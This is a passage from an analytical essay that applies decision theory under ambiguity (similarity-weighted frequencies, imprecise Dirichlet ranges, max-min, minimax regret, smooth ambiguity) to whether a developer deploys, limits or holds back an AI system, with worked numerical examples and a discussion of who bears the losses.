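The choice between deploying and holding depends on whether w is 0.05 or 0.2, and it is hard to defend either figure over the other by intuition. The disagreement matters less if the developer can also deploy with limits. On the earlier assumptions, limited deployment is the best of the three options whenever p is between 1.25% and 5%, which here means any w above about 0.036. Two reviewers who put w at 0.05 and 0.2 could therefore agree on a limited release even though they would disagree about a full one.

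Choosing a similarity w amounts to choosing how strong a prior to build from the old data. With w = 0.1, the predecessor provides a guess of 3% that counts as much as 100 imaginary runs. Using t = 3% and s = 100 in the imprecise Dirichlet model's formula, (k + s × t)/(n + s), gives 3/150, or 2.0% again.

The formula also works for tests of the new model under other conditions. If the model had 5 serious failures in 500 runs in a simplified test environment, and the developer gives those runs a weight of 0.3, they count as 150 runs with 1.5 failures. Adding the 50 clean runs and the predecessor's results at w = 0.1 gives an estimate of 4.5/300, or 1.5%. Each extra source of evidence needs its own weight, which someone has to justify.

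Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two main axioms. The first is that the order of the cases makes no difference. A developer who thinks recent runs matter more can include the date in each case's description. The second is the concatenation axiom, which requires the probabilities a person forms from two data sets combined to lie between those formed from each separately. If the new model's runs suggest 0 and the predecessor's suggest 3%, the combined estimate must be between the two. A developer who would deploy based on either data set alone must therefore also favour deploying based on both together.

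Billot and colleagues' theorem needs at least three possible outcomes, and the running example has two. They refer readers to a separate paper for the two-outcome case, but a developer could also record minor failures as a third outcome. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Wang, 2019), a comment on the original paper, strengthens the proof so that it also covers different cases that lead to the same probabilities. This matters for test data because clean runs on two different tasks may well lead to the same probabilities.

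### One observation and ten thousand

The concatenation axiom has the awkward consequence that adding exact copies of a data set to the original never changes the resulting probability, because that probability must lie between two equal numbers. Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2008) point out in *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies* that a single observation therefore has the same effect as ten thousand observations of the same case.

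In the example, 0 failures in 50 runs and 30 in 1,000 give an estimate of 2.0% when w is 0.1. So would 0 in 5,000 and 3,000 in 100,000. It may be reasonable for the estimate to stay the same, but a developer should be far more confident in it in the second case, and a single probability can't show that difference. With very little data, even the estimate is unreasonable, since a single serious failure and no other evidence would put it at 100%. Billot and colleagues recognise this and intend the formula for data sets much larger than 50 runs, but still too small to provide many exact matches for the present case.

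Eichberger and Guerdjikova repair the theory by letting a data set lead to a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and by applying the concatenation axiom only to data sets of equal length. For example, suppose one data set has two clean runs, another has two serious failures, and a third has one of each. Merging the first two gives the same cases as doubling the third, so the axiom requires the set of probabilities for the third to be a weighted average of the sets for the other two. The weights must stay the same if all three data sets grow in proportion. But the axiom no longer connects a data set of 50 runs with one of 5,000, so the longer one can lead to a narrower set of probabilities.

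From this axiom, together with the one about order and a technical condition, they derive a new version of the formula. Write T for the number of cases in the data set, f(c) for the share of them that are of type c, and w(c) for the similarity of that type to the present problem. The set of probabilities consists of all the values of

Σ w(c) f(c) q(c) / Σ w(c) f(c),

where each q(c) can be any member of the set that the person would hold after seeing case c, and nothing else, T times. The similarities are the same for all values of T (and unique, apart from a common factor), so more data can make a person more confident without changing how relevant each case is.

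The formula does not determine how fast the sets shrink, so Eichberger and Guerdjikova add two axioms about controlled experiments, in which every case has the same conditions and the same act. The learnability axiom requires the set of probabilities to shrink to a single probability, the observed frequency, as the number of observations grows without limit. The accumulation axiom requires that when two data sets have identical frequencies, the set of probabilities for the longer one lies inside the set for the shorter one. The imprecise Dirichlet model satisfies both axioms. With s = 2, its range would narrow from 0 to 3.85% after the 50 clean runs to 0 to 0.4% after 500.

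The accumulation axiom applies only to data sets with "identical frequencies", which restricts it severely. For example, it doesn't rank 100 observations, 99 of them with the same outcome, against 200 observations split evenly between two outcomes. Yet the smaller data set generally supports a forecast of 99% more strongly than the larger one supports any comparable forecast.

For the developer, then, the axiom applies to further testing only if the observed frequency stays the same. Suppose the 51st run ends in a serious failure. The observed frequency rises from 0 to about 2%, and the imprecise Dirichlet range becomes 1.9% to 5.7%. The new range is very slightly narrower, but it is not inside the old one. Most of it is above the break-even point, so the developer has a weaker case for deploying despite having more evidence.

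The two learning axioms also imply that, when conditions are constant, every observation must have the same similarity weight, whatever its outcome. A developer who believes that retraining fixed most of the old faults therefore can't give failures a lower weight than good runs. For example, giving the predecessor's 30 failures a weight of 0.05 and its 970 good runs a weight of 0.2 would lower the estimate to 1.5/245.5, or 0.6%, and deploying would seem to be worth about 0.7 per job. If all 30 failures came from a software tool that the new model no longer has, the developer should instead give a low weight to every run in which the predecessor used that tool, including the ones that went well.

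### When more data doesn't settle the matter

Learnability applies only to controlled experiments. Eichberger and Guerdjikova distinguish ambiguity that comes from having too few observations, which disappears as the data grow, from ambiguity that comes from observing cases unlike the one at hand, which can persist however much data there is. If a person doesn't know how the results of one action relate to those of another, observing the first for longer may not reduce their ambiguity about the second.

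Suppose the developer thinks that even knowing the predecessor's 3% failure rate exactly would show only that the new model's rate is between 1% and 5%. With w = 0.1, the predecessor's 1,000 runs count as 100 and have two thirds of the total weight. Ignoring the uncertainty in the new model's own 50 clean runs, the estimate ranges from 0.67% to 3.3%, and the value of deploying ranges from 0.67 to −0.67 per job. Now suppose the predecessor's data set grows to a million runs with the same failure rate. Its share of the weight rises to almost 100%, and the range widens to 1% to 5%, because the only effect of the additional runs is to reduce the weight of the new model's own results.

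A developer should therefore be wary of a safety argument that relies on how much earlier models have been used. Millions of jobs can establish an earlier model's failure rate almost exactly, but the developer may still not know whether the new model shares it.

The 2008 model has a weakness of its own here. The number T in the formula counts every case in the data set, including those with little relevance. Adding 1,000 loosely related runs to the new model's 50 can therefore narrow the part of the set that comes from those 50, as if the developer had tested the new model itself more thoroughly. Eichberger and Guerdjikova accept that equal length need not mean equal confidence, and they sketch an alternative in which confidence also depends on the mix of cases. For a safety decision, it would be better to count only relevant observations, as they do themselves in an example with draws from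 several urns. (Their 2013 model of preferences over data sets bears on the comparison of systems tested to different depths.)

The 2008 model suits safety work well because it lets a person learn from an outcome they had given zero probability. A Bayesian can never learn about a kind of event that started at zero, so they have to give every kind some probability in advance. In the 2008 model, a person may see the same result 1,000 times and give a certain other outcome no chance. If that outcome occurs on the next trial, they must give it a positive probability from then on. In the alternative version, they may also become less confident overall, which seems to be the right reaction when an AI model fails in a way nobody had thought of.

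### Who sets the similarity

Gilboa and Schmeidler treat similarity as generally subjective, like probability in the standard theory, and say it can differ from person to person. They add that in some applications the data may suggest a measure that everyone accepts. Billot and colleagues go further, calling the choice of similarity an empirical question that people should answer from past data. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already worked on statistical methods for this with Offer Lieberman and applied them to apartment rents in Tel Aviv. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, a review of the field, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2020) explain that a "correct" similarity makes sense when the aim is to predict, because people can then check the weights against what happens. They warn that for unstructured data the choice may be subjective and unrelated to the data.

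A developer with several generations of models can attempt such a check. Suppose the predecessor's own first 50 runs were also clean, and that the model before it had failed seriously in 50 of 1,000. The predecessor's rate turned out to be 3%. The similarity that would have predicted this after its first 50 runs solves

50w / (50 + 1,000w) = 0.03,

which gives w = 0.075. With that weight, the estimate for the new model is 1.8%, and deploying is worth 0.1 per job. But if the oldest model had failed 40 times instead of 50, the same calculation would give w = 0.15, an estimate of 2.25%, and a loss of about 0.13 per job. One pair of models is plainly too little to fix the weight. Even ten pairs would help only if the latest retraining was much like the earlier ones.

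Learning similarity from the data also creates a theoretical problem. Billot and colleagues list it as one of two situations in which their concatenation axiom is implausible. A new batch of runs may change the weight of all the old ones, so the combined estimate can fall outside the range of the separate estimates. Their formula is safer if the developer fixes the weights using older data before applying the formula to the new model.

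Researchers can also infer a person's similarity weights from their choices. *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable* (Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this that assumes nothing about the mathematical form of the weights. In the first experiment, 53 students in Rotterdam chose between two gambles on Dutch property. One paid out according to next month's change in the price of a house in South Holland, and the other according to the change for an apartment in North Brabant. Before each choice, the students saw how much prices had risen for other kinds of property, such as houses in North Holland or Limburg. Only some of these figures were true. The experimenters varied the figures until a student switched gambles.

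One student, for instance, preferred the South Holland house at the true figures, which included a rise of 6% a year for houses in Limburg. She became indifferent when the Limburg figure reached 19.8%, an increase of 13.8 points. Suppose she would also have become indifferent if the figure for houses in North Holland had fallen by 6.9 points. A change for Limburg would then have half as much influence on her choice as an equal change for North Holland. (Strictly, the method measures how much more a past case supports one gamble than the other.)

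The weights were plausible. Houses in North Holland counted in favour of the South Holland house, and apartments in Utrecht counted in favour of the North Brabant apartment. Houses in Limburg, which resemble the apartment in location and the South Holland house in type, had less influence than either. When the students faced the same choice again, they contradicted themselves 24% of the time. This fell to 7% in a second experiment, with 23 students and past cases that were easier to compare.

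The theory assumes that the relative weight of two cases doesn't depend on what else a person remembers. That assumption failed in the first experiment, where adding the Utrecht apartment significantly weakened the influence of the Limburg house (p = 0.007). Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that a house seemed weaker evidence about an apartment once people could also consider another apartment. The second experiment found no violation. Bleichrodt and colleagues also cite three earlier experiments in which case-based theory fitted people's choices better than some rival theories of choice under ambiguity. If the effect is real, the weight that a reviewer gives to the predecessor may depend on which other models' results are in the same report.

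These experiments show which weights people use, and they can't show whether those weights lead to good predictions. But the method is easy to adapt. A developer can ask each reviewer, "Given 50 clean runs of the new model, how many serious failures in the predecessor's 1,000 runs would leave you undecided between deploying and holding?" If a reviewer who uses the similarity formula answers k, the weight is

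w = 1/(k − 20).

If a reviewer answers 40 failures, the weight is 0.05. An answer of 30 gives 0.1, and 25 gives 0.2. Reviewers should answer before they know the predecessor's actual number. Otherwise, anyone who wants the release to go ahead can pick a weight just under 0.1.

### Official rules for reusing evidence

Companies and regulators seldom state similarity as a number. They are more likely to write a rule for when an earlier assessment can replace a new one, so in practice the earlier assessment counts either fully or not at all.

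The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers show compliance with the EU's AI Act, normally requires developers who sign it to bring in independent outside evaluators for their most capable models. They can skip this step for a particular large-scale risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on short, relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and there must be no other known change that would increase the risk.

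Under the rule, a more capable model's safety record can count as evidence for a less capable one, but a predecessor's record cannot count for a successor that is clearly better at dangerous tasks. This makes sense for risks that grow with capability. It is less useful for the developer in the example, who is worried about unreliable work, because a more capable model may well fail less often. And if the highest acceptable failure rate is 2%, a predecessor that failed 3% of the time could not serve as a safe reference.

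Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had been through one. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques also triggered an assessment. Measuring from the last fully assessed model was a good precaution, because otherwise a series of small improvements could have added up to a large one without a new assessment.

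Both rules are easier to apply than a similarity of 0.075, and an outsider can more easily check whether a company has followed them. But a fixed threshold treats a model just below it very differently from one just above it. Fourfold compute is also a measure of capability, and two equally capable models can fail at very different rates.

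## Choosing a rule for the decision

A developer who has weighed all the relevant runs usually has a range of failure rates. For the 50 clean runs alone, the imprecise Dirichlet range is 0 to 3.85%. Across that range, deploying is worth between +1 and −0.92 per job, while holding is worth 0, so the developer needs a decision rule as well as the evidence. The leading rules disagree about this case.

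### Averages, worst cases and mixtures

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. With a uniform prior, deploying is worth 0.04 per job, which narrowly favors deployment. This rule differs from most of its rivals in satisfying Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom stating that when two options have the same result in some situation, that result should not affect the choice between them.

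Under the max-min rule, the developer judges each option by its lowest expected value over the set of probabilities:

min over p of (1 − 50p) = −0.92.

Holding is worth 0 whatever p is, so the developer holds. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule in 1989. In *Attitude toward imprecise information* (2008), Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues explain that its characteristic axiom, uncertainty aversion, allows a person to prefer a mixture of two equally good options to either one alone, because the mixture is a hedge. For example, the side bet on serious failures is worth 50p − 1 per job. Its lowest value is −1, slightly worse than the −0.92 for deploying, but half of each is worth 0 at every p, so a max-min developer prefers the mixture to either part.

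Many people find it excessive to look only at the worst case. Gajdos and colleagues therefore also derive a milder rule, which gives weight ε to the worst case and 1 − ε to the centre of the set. In the example, the centre is the uniform prior's estimate, so deploying scores

ε × (−0.92) + (1 − ε) × 0.04.

This falls below 0 once ε exceeds 0.04. Even a developer who is only slightly averse to ambiguity will hold off on deploying, because deployment is so close to break-even at the central estimate.

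The α-max-min rule gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. Deploying scores

α × (−0.92) + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − 1.92α,

so the developer deploys if α is below 0.52. Since α = 0.5 treats the two ends equally, this is again nearly neutral. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, trace the rule to an axiom they call security-potential dominance. Roughly, one option is more secure than another if it clearly beats every guaranteed amount that the other clearly beats, and it has more potential if fewer guaranteed amounts clearly beat it. A person should prefer any option that is ahead on both counts. Deploying has more potential than holding but is less secure, so the axiom leaves this choice open, and it depends on α.

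Frick and colleagues also show that a person's choices aren't enough to identify both α and the set of probabilities. A developer with α = 0.75 and the range 0 to 3.85% values deployment at −0.44. A pure max-min developer with the range 0.96% to 2.88% gives it the same value, and the two would agree on every other bet on p. An outsider who sees their decisions can't tell moderate caution about a wide range from extreme caution about a narrow one. A company that wants an accountable rule should therefore write down how it gets the range from the data before it chooses α.

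It could measure α with bets that state a range of probabilities, which Hill (2021) uses in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* to separate the two quantities. For example, a reviewer might say how much guaranteed money is as good as a prize with a chance of winning somewhere between 25% and 75%. A reviewer who values money in proportion to its amount and answers 45% of the prize has an α of 0.6. The answer may not show caution, because people are seldom averse to ambiguity in every situation, as Hill notes. When the urns hold ten colours instead of two, many would rather bet on a colour from the urn with unknown contents.

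The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, keeps every value of p in play. The developer assigns weights to the possible values of p, works out the expected value at each one, and passes it through a curve φ before averaging:

score = weighted average of φ(1 − 50p).

If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected value. If φ bends downwards, bad values of p count for more. The main assumption is that people treat uncertainty about which p is right as another gamble, and apply expected utility to that gamble too.

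Suppose the developer puts equal weight on the two ends of the range and uses the exponential curve φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. Holding scores −1, and deploying scores

−(e^(−a) + e^(0.92a))/2.

At a = 0.05 this is just above −1, so the developer deploys, and at a = 0.1 it is just below −1, so the developer holds. The decision switches at about a = 0.08, which is very mild aversion. A developer with that value of a would give up only about 0.04 per job to avoid an even chance that deployment is worth +1 or −1 per job. But the weights matter more than the curve here. If the developer gives the good end a weight of 60% instead of 50%, the decision switches at about a = 0.51.

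Unlike the other rules, the exponential version also depends on the scale of the release. If the developer applies the curve to the total value of 1,000 jobs instead of one, the switch comes at 0.00008. Scale matters because the unknown p is the same for every job, so a large release averages out ordinary bad luck but not the ambiguity. A developer with this attitude might reasonably accept a small release and refuse a large one.

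### Regret and partial release

Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, the developer compares each option with the one that would have been best for the true value of p:

regret = value of the best option at p − value of the chosen option at p.

The developer then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. The largest regret from deploying is 0.92, which occurs when p is 3.85%, because holding would have been better by that amount. The largest regret from holding is 1, which occurs when p is 0. So the developer deploys, though the margin is again small.

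The econometrician Charles Manski has argued for this rule since the early 2000s. His typical decision maker is a health planner choosing a treatment for a whole population after a small trial. He objects that max-min can lead such a planner to ignore the trial completely. In the deployment example, suppose that before testing, when p could be anything from 0 to 100%, the developer considers the plan "deploy only if all 50 runs are clean". A system with a p of 3.9% would pass about 14% of the time and then lose 0.95 per job, so for that system the plan is worth −0.13 per job on average. Never deploying guarantees 0. A max-min developer would therefore plan never to deploy, whatever the tests showed. Even a million runs would not change that, because a system slightly worse than break-even always has some chance of passing.

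Minimizing the largest regret gives a more sensible answer, which is to deploy only after a clean record. This plan uses the data, and its largest regret is 0.20, when p is about 0.9% and the developer wrongly holds back a good system 36% of the time. A plan that tolerates one failure in 50 has a largest regret of 0.42. Never deploying has a largest regret of 1, which occurs if the system is perfect.

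Jörg Stoye worked out exact minimax-regret rules for small samples in a 2009 paper. When a trial gives two new treatments to equal numbers of patients, the rule is to adopt the one that did better, however small the trial. This is encouraging for people who have to act on little evidence, but it also shows that the rule adds no special caution about new things. A developer who wants that caution would need to build it into the values, for example by assigning a serious failure a loss of more than 50.

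Manski objects to max-min as a way of planning before the test results are known, so his objection has less force once the developer has used the tests to narrow the range. A developer who applies max-min to the imprecise Dirichlet range will deploy after 99 clean runs.

Regret also gives a reason to release the system for only some of its jobs. If the developer releases it for a share r of them, the regret is 1 − r when p is 0 and 0.92r when p is 3.85%. These are equal at r = 0.52, where the largest regret is 0.48, about half that of full deployment or holding. Manski calls this diversification, by analogy with an investor who spreads their money across several assets. A partial release also produces evidence about the system in real use.

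The other rules treat partial release differently. An expected-value developer releases the system for every job, because each extra job adds 0.04 to the expected value. A max-min developer releases it for none, because each extra job lowers the worst case. Under the smooth model with equal weights, the best share of jobs is about 0.042/a, capped at full release. A developer with a = 0.42, far above the switching point of 0.08, would still release the system for 10% of jobs, since ambiguity hardly matters when the stakes are small.

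The 52% figure has weaknesses too. It comes from applying regret to the range after the tests, whereas a developer who had applied regret to the plan before the tests would have released the system fully after a clean record. The figure also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of jobs. If the danger is that the system will leak secret data or teach one skilled attacker something new, releasing it for half the jobs may do nearly as much damage as releasing it for all of them. A partial release also treats similar users differently, which is easier to defend if the developer chooses at random who gets access.

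### Adding limits to the list of options

So far the only options have been to deploy fully, deploy partly, or hold. Under the example's initial assumptions, deployment with limits is worth 0.5 − 10p per job, or between 0.12 and 0.50 over the range of p.

| Rule | Deploy or hold only | With limited deployment also available |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, uniform prior | Deploy (0.04 against 0) | Limits (0.31) |
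| Max-min | Hold (0 against −0.92) | Limits (0.12) |
| α-max-min | Deploy if α < 0.52 | Deploy fully if α < 0.325, otherwise limits |
| Minimax regret, no partial release | Deploy (largest regret 0.92 against 1) | Limits (largest regret 0.50) |
| Smooth model, equal weights | Deploy if a < 0.08 | Limits at any a |

Adding limited deployment as an option removes almost all the disagreement between the rules. It has a higher expected value than holding at every p in the range, so it ranks above holding even under the strictest rule, Truman Bewley's, which ranks one option above another only if its expected value is higher for every probability in the set. Bewley's rule doesn't rank full deployment against either holding or limited deployment. A developer stuck between two rules may therefore do better to look for another option than to try to settle which rule is right. But the agreement depends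 on the limits working as assumed. If the human check cut the loss from a failure only to 30, limited deployment would be worth 0.5 − 30p, its worst case would be −0.65, and a max-min developer would hold.

The table doesn't show that adding a third option can reverse how regret ranks the other two. Without limited deployment on the list, full deployment has a smaller largest regret than holding, 0.92 against 1. With limited deployment on the list, the best choice at p = 3.85% is worth 0.12 instead of 0, so the largest regret of full deployment rises to 1.04 while that of holding stays at 1. Many economists regard such reversals as a serious defect. Stoye's axioms for regret allow them but keep the weaker condition that adding an option must not change the choice if that option would never be the best, whatever p turned out to be.

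Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends this kind of dependence. He argues that a rational person should aim for robust choices rather than avoid ambiguity as such, and that which choices are robust depends on the options available. This is believable in the deployment example, because a developer who chooses a full release is more to blame for any harm if a safe compromise was available. But it also means that anyone in the company who controls the list of options can influence the ranking, so the developer should settle the list before anyone ranks the options.

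### Trusting the data more as they accumulate

The rules so far take the range as given. Gonzales and Jaffray, in *Imprecise Sampling and Direct Decision Making*, start from the data instead. In their example, someone has drawn N balls, all white, from an urn with red, black and white balls. A gamble pays $20 on white and $10 on black but loses $100 on red, and the alternative pays nothing. A cautious person may well refuse the gamble after one white ball but should accept it after enough of them. The average observed payoff is $20 in both cases, so a good rule must also account for the sample size and for outcomes nobody has seen yet.

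They prove that, under four axioms, the ranking of options depends only on the average value in the data, the worst and best possible outcomes, and N. Under the most distinctive axiom, a person who prefers one of two options with the same possible outcomes should still prefer it if a second sample exactly repeats the first. Another axiom requires the average in the data to determine the ranking once the sample is large enough. Of the remaining two, one requires the ranking to be complete and consistent, and the other rules out preferring an option that is worse in every situation.

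One formula that Gonzales and Jaffray suggest is

score = λ_N × average value in the data + (1 − λ_N) × (a term for the worst and best outcomes).

To apply it to the developer, let λ_N be N/(N + 2), and let the last term be α × worst + (1 − α) × best. A job can end at −49 or at +1, and the average after a clean record is 1. After 50 runs the score for deploying is

(50/52) × 1 + (2/52) × (1 − 50α) = 1 − 1.92α.

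This equals the α-max-min score over the imprecise Dirichlet range for any number of runs. With these weights, the developer can therefore get the same answer without using a set of probabilities.

| Clean runs | Weight on the worst and best outcomes | Deploy if α is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.12 |
| 50 | 3.8% | 0.52 |
| 99 | 2.0% | any α |

The falling weight in the middle column comes from the choice of λ_N. Gonzales and Jaffray expect people to trust the observed frequencies more as the sample grows, but their axioms guarantee this only in the limit. They say a batch of very vague new data might reduce that trust. They also had no procedure for measuring the weights.

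Gonzales and Jaffray's model also covers unclear runs, which reviewers can't score. Such a run enters the average as "either −49 or +1", and the person's pessimism determines where between the two it is valued. If the developer uses the same α for unclear runs as for unseen outcomes, one unclear run among the 50 lowers the threshold for deploying from 0.52 to 0.35. Gonzales and Jaffray treat the two kinds of pessimism separately, because distrusting a small sample is different from distrusting a vague record, but they suspect that both come from one psychological trait.

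The model's dependence on the worst *possible* outcome is awkward for AI safety. If someone adds a catastrophe worth −10,000 to the list of a job's possible outcomes, the threshold after 50 clean runs drops from 0.52 to 0.0026, even though no run has come close to a catastrophe. Two careful teams with the same data could disagree only because one listed more possible outcomes. The imprecise Dirichlet model has the same feature if the developer counts catastrophes as a separate outcome. Fifty runs may indeed provide almost no evidence about catastrophes, but then the developer needs other evidence, which a rule for small samples can't replace.

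### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Most of these rules allow a person to dislike ambiguity as such. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that this dislike is a mistake rather than a rational attitude. They do not apply this criticism to minimax regret or Bewley's rule. Their test is whether people would stand by their choices after seeing all the consequences, and they think ambiguity-averse people would be embarrassed by theirs.

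A draft of the paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), uses another of Ellsberg's urns as an example. The urn contains 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. With a prize of 10, most people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference, which violates the sure-thing principle.

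Now suppose a player can buy an extra in advance for 3, which makes a yellow ball pay 10 instead of nothing. The player then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. A max-min player who buys the extra plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known probability of 2/3. The plan is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67. If the price is above 3.33, the player doesn't buy and plans to bet on black, which has a known probability of 1/3 and is worth 3.33. In both cases, if the ball isn't yellow, the player faces the same choice between black and red. A player who sticks to the plan bets on red after paying and on black after not paying, so the choice depends on whether the player has already spent the money.

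A player who instead reconsiders after hearing that the ball isn't yellow may abandon the original plan. Someone who foresees this might pay not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that a theory that permits this can't be a theory of rational choice.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but rejects the verdict drawn from them. Theorists would like to allow every attitude to ambiguity, to have people carry out their plans, and to have them ignore everything that can no longer happen. The last two together amount to the sure-thing principle, so no theory can have all three in full. The player who sticks to the plan still considers what can no longer happen, while the player who refuses news would not automatically carry out the original plan. The second player still values news, but values committing to the original plan more. Siniscalchi agrees with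 his opponents that nobody should choose an option that is worse in every situation. Beyond such minimal requirements, he sees no standard of rationality that would make everyone ashamed of the same choices.

The reply shows that ambiguity aversion can be coherent, but not that it is wise. A company whose release decisions depended on how much it had already spent would have trouble explaining them to a regulator.

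Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, attack the alternative instead. They entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker, John, into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The results ranged from 25% to 53% for John, and from 11% to 27% for his wife Lisa. John may accept from Savage's axioms that he ought to have a single probability, but the axioms don't determine which one. If he has good reasons for his choice, other people should share it, and if he has none, Gilboa and Marinacci ask why he should base an important decision on it. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler likewise argue in *Rationality of Belief* that people often don't have enough information to form a prior. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein, two of the critics, accept in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

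The developer's data, for example, give no reason to prefer the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior, yet deploying beats holding only narrowly under the first and comfortably under the second. But using a set of probabilities still involves arbitrary choices. With s = 1 instead of s = 2 in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the whole range is below the break-even point, so the developer deploys under every one of these rules. The disagreement between max-min and expected value in the example therefore comes as much from the choice of s as from any attitude to ambiguity. The defence is a stronger case for reporting a range than for judging the range by its worst end.

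Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn out of habit. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so it is sensible to be suspicious, and people stay suspicious in experiments where nobody can cheat. Nobody manipulates how often an honest user's routine job goes wrong, so on this account ambiguity alone gives developers no reason for extra caution about such jobs. But an attacker will search for requests that make the system fail, and a team that wants its product released may choose which tests to report. Caution about unknown odds is sensible in those cases, even if avoiding Ellsberg's unknown urn is a mistake.

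### Whose caution counts

Writers on both sides of this dispute describe the theory as treating attitudes to ambiguity as a matter of taste, like attitudes to risk. That makes sense for a gambler who bears all the losses, but a developer's taste for ambiguity gives a bystander no reason to accept a release.

Before asking whose attitude to use, the developer has to count everyone's losses. Suppose that of the 50 lost in a serious failure, the developer bears 5, in refunds and repairs, and other people bear 45. If the developer counts only its own losses, its value from deploying is 1 − 5p per job, which is between 0.81 and 1 over the range, so it will deploy even if it looks only at the worst case. The other people's value is −45p per job, between 0 and −1.73. Even a very cautious rule doesn't protect them if the calculation leaves out their losses.

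Even after the losses are included, the developer can't replace its own attitude to ambiguity with a single public one, because people's attitudes differ. In Bricet's experiment, most participants chose as if they had a single probability, while some tended to seek ambiguity and others to avoid it. With a threshold of α = 0.52, small differences between people are enough to change the decision.

Gilboa (2026), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, calls a preference objectively rational if the person who holds it can convince any reasonable decision maker that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody can convince that person that it is wrong. He also suggests that classical statistics is for making a point to others and Bayesian statistics is for deciding for oneself. When other people bear most of the harm, there is a good case for requiring objective rationality. A developer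 whose argument for release depends on an α of 0.3 or on one particular prior has a reason that is acceptable for a private decision but that won't persuade a bystander who would choose a different α or prior.

By that standard, 50 clean runs don't settle the choice between full deployment and holding, because each is better for some p in the range. Limited deployment is better than holding at every p in the range when everyone's gains and losses are added together. But bystanders who share the losses and not the gains would still prefer that the developer hold. If they bear 9 of the remaining loss of 10, they lose up to 0.35 per job on average. The developer could compensate them in full and still gain 0.12, and offering to do so would make the argument for limited deployment much harder to reject.

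Requiring objective rationality often leaves the choice undecided, so someone must specify a default. Bewley proposed that people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution being considered. For a new AI system, the status quo is usually not deploying it, so the bystanders' claim would normally prevail, which is fair to everyone only if holding the system back is harmless.

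### When holding is uncertain too

The value of 0 for holding is an assumption. A hospital without the new system still treats patients, using an older model or overworked staff, and both also make mistakes.

Suppose users do the same jobs with the predecessor while the developer holds, and the predecessor failed seriously in 30 of 1,000 runs. The imprecise Dirichlet range for its failure rate is 2.99% to 3.19%, so holding is worth between −0.50 and −0.60 per job. Deploying is still worth between +1 and −0.92.

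| Rule | Holding worth 0 | Holding means using the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Hold | Hold (−0.60 against −0.92) |
| α-max-min | Deploy if α < 0.52 | Deploy if α < 0.82 |
| Minimax regret | Deploy (0.92 against 1) | Deploy (0.43 against 1.60) |
| Minimax regret, partial release | Release for 52% of jobs | Release for 79% of jobs |

A developer who follows the max-min rule still holds off on deploying, because the new system might be worse. The developer does so knowing that waiting will almost certainly lose about half a job's value on every job.

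The max-min choice reverses if the alternative is more ambiguous than the new system. Suppose users would switch to another company's model, and the developer knows only that this model's failure rate is between 0 and 6%. Holding is then worth between +1 and −2. Its worst case is worse than the worst case of deploying, so a developer using the max-min rule deploys, as does one using the α-max-min rule with any α above 0. A developer therefore can't assume that holding is the cautious choice without checking what users would do instead.

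These calculations treat the two failure rates as unrelated, which may be wrong. If both systems fail on the same difficult jobs, their failure rates rise and fall together. Suppose the developer is confident that the other model always fails one percentage point more often than the new one. Deploying is then better by 0.5 per job at every p, and the only uncertainty is how badly both will do. Max-min and α-max-min score each option separately, so the final scores can hide this link. Regret and Bewley's rule account for it by comparing the options at each p. A developer who thinks the systems share their faults should start with the difference between their failure rates, which can be estimated directly by testing both on the same jobs.

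Uncertainty about the status quo also gives anyone who wants to release a system a convenient argument. A developer can nearly always point to a worse product that people might use instead, and can leave its failure rate vague. The argument deserves weight when there is evidence that users would switch and a record of how the alternative performs, such as the predecessor's 1,000 runs. Without that evidence, the estimated outcomes of holding the system back span a wide range only because nobody has checked, and checking may take less work than another round of tests on the new system.

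## Comparing systems tested to different depths

A developer may have to choose between two systems when one has been tested much more than the other. Suppose system A failed seriously once in 50 runs and system B failed 10 times in 500. Both have an observed failure rate of 2%, the break-even point for full deployment. But the imprecise Dirichlet model, again with s = 2, gives very different ranges for their probability of failure.

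| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 1 in 50 runs | 10 in 500 runs |
| Range for p | 1.9% to 5.8% | 2.0% to 2.4% |
| Value of full deployment, per job | −1.88 to 0.04 | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| Value of deployment with limits, per job | −0.08 to 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

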